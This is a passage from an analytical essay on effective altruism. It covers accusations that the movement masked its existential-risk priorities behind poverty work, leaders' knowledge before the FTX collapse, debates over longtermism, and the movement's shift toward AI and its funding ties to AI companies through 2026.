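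She found good evidence that existential risk was part of the movement early on. In 2012, the year the movement formally began, MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to start out concerned about poverty or animals, then hear the arguments about existential risk, which "often" convinced them. Ord had worked with Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007, when he thought of Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped make its first logo. The 2004 collaboration was a paper on human enhancement, so it doesn't show that Ord was worried about AI then. Ord's acknowledgements in *The Precipice* are better evidence, because he writes there that he thinks Bostrom introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003, and that they have been talking about it ever since.

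There is also evidence that some members wanted to keep quiet about existential risk. In 2011 a high-school student remarked on the Felicifia forum that the group that became 80,000 Hours always seemed to talk about lives saved. A leader of Giving What We Can, posting as "utilitymonster", replied that this was exactly the right thing to do in public, and that the group should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it brought people to "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI charities like himself agreed that they should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Gleiberman quotes these damaging remarks at length.

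Still, they don't prove that poverty work was only bait. In the same 2011 exchange, utilitymonster guessed that only 10–15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was heavily interested in existential risk. Other insiders objected to the tactic. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan told members to say openly which cause they thought best. By 2019 a guide for local groups warned that newcomers who heard only about poverty might later feel misled.

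Gleiberman's choice of texts probably made messaging look more important than it was. She gave priority to posts by leaders and committed members, and to posts about outreach and how to talk about the movement, which naturally discuss what to say to newcomers. Her finding that the movement's "core" cared most about AI is also not very surprising, because she calls people who see the movement as a way to fight poverty "grassroots effective altruists" and contrasts them with the core. She does acknowledge that some deeply involved members still worked on poverty.

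Gleiberman's account is also hard to reconcile with the funding. In 2019 poverty still received more than four times as much money as AI, which would be strange if poverty were a cause kept only for show. Her account does not fit Karnofsky well either, since he ran the largest funder and had long doubted that early work on AI could help. Gleiberman herself says that leaders endorsed AI safety more openly from about 2016 or 2017 and that members who resisted this seemed to drift away, so for those members the movement had changed, whatever its founders had believed in 2007.

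Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott draw on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism, among many others. They write that many effective altruism organisations shifted from global poverty to AI risk. One member recalled that at first the movement was largely about scaling up poverty programmes that people believed had strong evidence behind them. Another said that expensive trials often showed "barely any difference" and that people had "gotten tired of that level of rigour". If that feeling was common, some members may have moved because poverty research disappointed them, rather than because anyone had planned the shift.

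One member replied to Gleiberman on the EA Forum that ambiguity is built into the movement. "Do the most good" is broad enough to lead to different causes under different assumptions. Someone who thinks we can't influence the distant future will probably choose malaria nets, while someone who thinks we can, and that nothing matters more, will probably choose AI. Two people can therefore sincerely use the same words to mean different things, though this doesn't excuse choosing those words to hide which meaning you intend.

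Gleiberman also connects the movement's ideas to transhumanism, which she discusses further in a companion paper, *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better*. In remarks at the Oxford Union in March 2026, Crary (2026) traced longtermism to the transhumanism of 1990s Silicon Valley. This ancestry seems plausible given Bostrom's role, but it would not by itself show that anyone hid the idea.

An attentive outsider could see effective altruism's interest in existential risk by 2015, seven years before the profile. In her review that year, Srinivasan cited a Vox report that existential risk had dominated much of the movement's big conference at Google's headquarters. She wrote that AI was the danger effective altruists "like to worry about most", and joked about giving up on malaria nets because of a robot apocalypse. Singer's book of the same year ended with a chapter on existential risk,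 though he treated it as a topic for the more philosophical members.

Srinivasan apparently could not see MacAskill's own view. She listed the issues "closest to MacAskill's heart" as cost-effective philanthropy, global poverty and career choice. Yet in November 2012 he had written on LessWrong that poverty relief is "dwarfed" by work on existential risk if you take the arguments for it seriously. While promoting his 2022 book, he said that longtermism had left him cold at first and that he took a long time to accept it. The two statements are compatible, since he could have taken the arguments seriously for years before they convinced him. But readers of his first book, which was mostly about poverty, would have had little idea that he was considering them.

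The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt later made the most extreme version of the charge. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* drew heavily on Gleiberman's research and concluded that the founders had planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Gleiberman had not gone that far, and had no doubt that everyone in the movement sincerely believed they were doing good.

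Some members did feel deceived. Sam Hilton, who had organised groups for the movement, felt that his career coach at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push him towards AI. Another member took several years to accept longtermism but "never felt duped". The case against the founders is weaker, because many of the frankest quotations come from people who did not found the Centre for Effective Altruism, such as Yudkowsky and Alexander. The quotations are also about publicity and recruitment, and don't show that anyone spent donations for malaria nets on AI. Weiss-Blatt leaves out the "if" when she returns to MacAskill's 2012 remark in her conclusion.

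## From the FTX collapse to December 2026

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three months after the profile appeared. FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to prop up Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. In March 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. The Future Fund ended along with the exchange.

MacAskill had been an unpaid adviser to the fund and resigned in a short email. In a Twitter thread soon afterwards, he wrote that he didn't know which was stronger, his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried or his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He said that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles, and pointed to relevant passages in his own book and in Ord's. He had once thought worries about people misusing the movement's ideas were speculative, and admitted that he had probably been wrong.

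Members wanted to hear more about MacAskill's part. He had given a talk at MIT about earning to give in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student there, and later cited him as proof that the idea worked. Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill now works, has collected his public remarks about Bankman-Fried. In one interview, the economist Steven Levitt asked whether people who go into banking to do good tend to lose their ideals. MacAskill answered that this "corruption worry" didn't seem to be coming true for committed members, partly because the community praised people who kept their promises, and he named Bankman-Fried as his biggest success story.

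### What the leaders knew

Lewis-Kraus wrote about the movement again in December 2022, in an online article about complicity. Members discussed it on the EA Forum under the title *Insider EA content in Gideon Lewis-Kraus's recent New Yorker*, largely because he had obtained messages from a private Slack group of senior figures, who also met once a year by invitation. In July one of them had warned the others that Bankman-Fried had a very bad reputation in some circles, but treated this mainly as a public-relations problem.

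MacAskill told Lewis-Kraus that he had no clue about any fraud and didn't recall seeing the warnings. He had also helped spread the story that Bankman-Fried lived frugally. He said this was his honest impression, since Bankman-Fried drove a Corolla and had nine roommates. One commenter attributed this to ordinary bias, saying that a billionaire in a Corolla is more memorable than one with a luxury flat in the Bahamas.

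Members disagreed about the leak itself. One thought it would make everyone more guarded, and that only serious wrongdoing could justify it. Another found it strange that people who preached honesty held secret meetings about who might make them look bad. A third, who had worked on investigative stories for about 15 years, saw nothing very troubling except the "excessive focus on PR". When the group discussed the investor Peter Thiel, a Future Fund researcher had said Thiel might be a useful ally because he was trying to buy some Senate seats. A commenter worried that Lewis-Kraus had quoted so much about publicity and so little about right and wrong. Lewis-Kraus chose the quotations, so they can't establish what else the group discussed, but they support his earlier description of a core group that managed the movement's message.

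In April 2024, MacAskill gave a fuller account in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024). He attributed the long delay mostly to legal advice. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, had hired a law firm to investigate its links with FTX. The firm told him that it had nearly resigned over his draft statement.

MacAskill had known about a dispute at Alameda in early 2018, when a group of Bankman-Fried's colleagues tried to buy him out and left after he refused. They told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried was reckless, bad at managing conflict and inclined to double down, and they expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX made billions instead, MacAskill concluded that the colleagues had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several of them seemed to agree, since they took grants from the Future Fund, advised it or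 traded on FTX.

A commenter replied that such evidence was "completely meaningless", because staying on good terms with FTX meant staying close to its money. That is a fair point about the grants, but it doesn't explain why some former colleagues kept a large part of their own savings on the exchange, which nobody would do to please a funder. More seriously, another commenter noted that MacAskill's account mentioned only complaints about competence, whereas Time magazine had reported that people raised ethical concerns with him directly. Time had also quoted a document in which former colleagues wrote that Bankman-Fried would lie for his own gain.

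In November 2021, at least one member had privately estimated a 10% chance per year that FTX's customers would lose money, though he was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud. He told someone about his concerns but later found that the person had forgotten most of them. By March 2022 he had lowered his estimate to 5%, and he lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy.

### Cremer's essay and the question of power

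In a January 2023 essay in Vox, Cremer described a Halloween gathering, days before the collapse, at which effective altruists joked that the best costume would be a crypto crash. They made a point of preparing for unlikely disasters, yet they had tied their reputation to a gambler, Sam Bankman-Fried. She blamed the movement's institutions, which had no good way of questioning powerful people or slowing them down.

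Some members thought this was hindsight, because Sequoia and SoftBank, investment firms with far more financial expertise, had also missed the fraud. Their critics answered that prominent members had known Bankman-Fried for years, much longer than any investor spends checking a company. Both points can be right because they concern different people. A student with a small grant had no reason to audit FTX, but leaders who had heard the 2018 complaints and accepted large sums knew enough to investigate and had a responsibility to do so.

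Cremer also described a 2019 draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism that scored people by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Applicants earned points for an IQ above 120. People who worked on AI or for the movement's own organisations scored highest, while those who worked on poverty or climate change scored low. One member called it an ordinary charity contact database, and another replied that such databases don't usually record IQ. The person who wrote the draft told Cremer that he had discarded the measure. Even so, someone at the movement's central organisation was already ranking people by cause three years before the profile.

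The collapse made more people receptive to Cremer's earlier proposals. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* suggested paying her to help with reform. In *I’m less approving of the EA community now* (2022), a member still supported the movement's principles but planned to be especially cautious about organisations linked to MacAskill. A few months after the collapse, a group wrote a long critique anonymously because its members feared for their careers and funding, a fear Cremer had reported in 2021.

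MacAskill accepted some of this. In 2023 he wrote in *William_MacAskill’s Quick takes* that he had become wary of the movement's high level of trust and wanted stronger governance. He planned to leave the board of Effective Ventures UK after 11 years and to stop being "the face of" effective altruism. But he thought the movement would always depend on a few donors, because a few people own so much of the world's wealth. Even GiveWell, which seeks ordinary donors, got 51% of its money from Open Philanthropy.

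He later explained how hard it was to find other large donors. In its early days, 80,000 Hours spent a whole day hosting a very rich visitor, who gave £5,000. He thought the movement was "incredibly lucky" to have Moskovitz and Tuna, and that they deserved about 99 parts praise to one part criticism. But relying on them had a drawback. According to the same post, they had narrowed the range of causes they funded, so Forethought was unlikely to get their money for the time being. Less prominent members have good reason to consider what these donors want, since even the movement's best-known founder can fall outside their priorities.

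### Whether longtermism was to blame

The case for blaming the movement's ideas starts with risk. People who earn money for themselves benefit less from their second million than from their first, so they have good reason to avoid large gambles. Donors have less reason to avoid them, because their second million may do almost as much good as their first. MacAskill used FTX to illustrate this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2022. Bankman-Fried had given FTX a 20% chance of success. A 20% chance of his eventual $24 billion is worth $4.8 billion on average, far more than he could have earned at his old trading firm. A founder can take that bet honestly, but Bankman-Fried gambled with his customers' money, and the calculation doesn't include what they could lose.

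Someone raising money for malaria nets could reason in the same way, so the argument doesn't depend on longtermism. Longtermism might still make it more tempting, because almost any ordinary harm looks small beside trillions of future lives. Nobody has shown that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way when he took the deposits. It isn't clear how firmly he held his views, since he had favoured animal welfare before he turned to AI and contradicted himself about malaria nets.

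The Vox journalist Dylan Matthews doubted that longtermism, earning to give or billionaires' money was the problem in itself, and blamed a culture that was "deeply immature and myopic". Chappell (2022), in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, thought this was the best part of Matthews's article, but disagreed with the conclusions Matthews drew from it. Cremer didn't think longtermism was the main cause either. She objected that claims about the distant future are hard to check, which makes it easier for people to rationalise what they already want to do.

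Others criticized the whole philosophy, including the philosopher Leif Wenar, whose article "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" appeared in Wired after the sentencing. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called the article a "mighty" takedown, but also found Richard Pettigrew's criticism of Wenar sensible. MacAskill told the podcaster Sam Harris that FTX had not made him reconsider the movement's principles. According to a recap by a listener called JWS, posted under AnonymousTurtle's *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (2024), Harris compared rejecting effective altruism over Bankman-Fried to rejecting vegetarianism over Hitler's diet. The comparison is too generous to effective altruism. Hitler's diet had nothing to do with his crimes, but Bankman-Fried went into finance because of an argument MacAskill had made to him.

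In a comment on MacAskill's 2024 post, one member argued that effective altruists make up about a millionth of the world's population but had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history. That percentage rests on a single case, and any small group with one fraudster on that scale would look just as bad. His more useful evidence is that there had been other crypto-related crimes in and around the community, and that many people at FTX had believed in Bankman-Fried's mission. This makes it plausible that the movement contributed to the fraud by supplying talent and trust, even if longtermism did not motivate it.

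The collapse also damaged longtermism's credibility. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had foreseen the "existential risk" to the fund itself, and he doubted that they could predict dangers to humanity. MacAskill had at least mentioned in May 2022 that a crash could shrink the movement's funds. But the movement had public information and years of contact with FTX, yet members who saw warning signs failed to act on them. It is reasonable to expect them to do worse with a technology that nobody has dealt with before.

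### The turn to advanced AI

The loss of the Future Fund did not lead the movement to refocus on global poverty. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on advanced AI. That autumn, MacAskill reported in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups at universities. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert.) Some people who worked on AI now saw effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that had served its purpose. Others wanted it to return to work on global poverty, animal welfare and effective giving.

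MacAskill proposed that the movement help society get through the arrival of AGI while continuing its existing work. He argued that technical AI safety already attracted plenty of people, and that new researchers in the field could earn about $1 million a year including shares. Far fewer people worked on other problems, such as how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power or whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. He suggested that about 15% of members work on these neglected problems at first, rising to 30% or more. He also thought university groups should cover them, because a typical 20-year-old member would need about three years to start contributing to AI safety, and by then it might be too late.

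He no longer thought the case for AI work depended much on longtermism. He wrote that change would come so quickly that a common-sense concern for future generations was probably enough. This brought him closer to Nanda and Alexander, who had left longtermism out of their case for AI work in 2022. He still thought the movement had gone too far since 2022 in playing down longtermism and effective altruism.

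MacAskill also wrote that, after FTX, the movement's core had adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for its brand instead of what was true. He thought this had failed even as publicity and was "corrosive to EA's soul". He had the impression that communications staff wanted to play down the movement's focus on AI. Dissenters had made very similar criticisms to Lewis-Kraus three years earlier.

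Members raised different objections. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. It warns that building organisations and political alliances while leaving the moral ideas behind is dangerous. One person replied to MacAskill that a movement doesn't need a stream of new ideas to succeed, and listed what members were already achieving, including progress against factory farming. MacAskill answered that effective altruists are supposed to do the most good they can, and that choosing the wrong priorities could waste much of their effort. Another commenter wanted a less intellectual movement in which everyone could see who was in charge.

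The same list of achievements included a record $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, slightly more than the $295 million they gave in 2021. Poverty work had therefore kept its wider support even as leading members moved to AI. Total giving has also grown. According to *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile article in Compact, six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, three times what 80,000 Hours estimated the whole movement gave in 2019. The two totals cover different groups of funders, so the real growth may be smaller or larger, and neither shows how much of the new money went to AI.

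### Autumn 2026

In mid-September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the country would stay dominant in AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) saw the attacks as a way to discredit wider fears about AI before those fears led to regulation. The movement was easy to attack because 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey leaned left and most were young, white, male and highly educated.

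The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had given loud warnings the week before. AI came last in MacAskill's message tests in 2022, but worrying about it no longer marks someone as a member of a strange philosophical movement. The blogger Venkatesh Rao had known people in that world for nearly 20 years without taking them very seriously, but in *EA Safety* (2026) he considered them "too big and consequential to safely ignore".

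The left attacked the movement too. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, scorned the White House but argued that Silicon Valley's rich had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thought the movement had grown too close to AI companies to stand in their way and too willing to hand the future to AI. The Pentagon's complaint was the opposite, that the movement was obstructing the industry. Both criticisms have some basis, since many members believe AI could kill everyone and also work for the companies building it.

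Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) revived the profile's complaint about money circulating inside the movement. It pointed to Manifund, a fundraising body that had recently hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, who had been convicted of fraud. The news is unlikely to have pleased members who had spent four years distancing themselves from FTX. But one administrative appointment is weak evidence of where the movement's donations go, and GiveWell's $310 million was meant for strangers abroad.

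The larger question is what happens to the money from Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called the company "basically an EA organization" and predicted that the sale would bring the movement "billions and billions of dollars". A year earlier, MacAskill had expected hundreds of people whose wealth depended on AI to give billions between them. Hundreds of donors would make the movement less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but if most hold shares in one company, their giving will rise and fall together.

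It would also create a conflict of interest that FTX did not. In one member's account of how this could work, effective altruism sends people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and they donate to the organisations that are supposed to evaluate and oversee those companies. Even if nobody gives orders, an evaluator may hesitate to hurt the share price its funding depends on.

Defenders can reply that people who think AI is dangerous should want to be where others are building it. The member who listed the movement's recent successes included its influence at Anthropic. MacAskill also argues that people shaped by effective altruism do unusually valuable safety work because they notice what others neglect and make personal sacrifices. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave up a large part of his family's wealth to speak freely about the company. Anthropic's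 employees will have much more to lose if they face the same choice.
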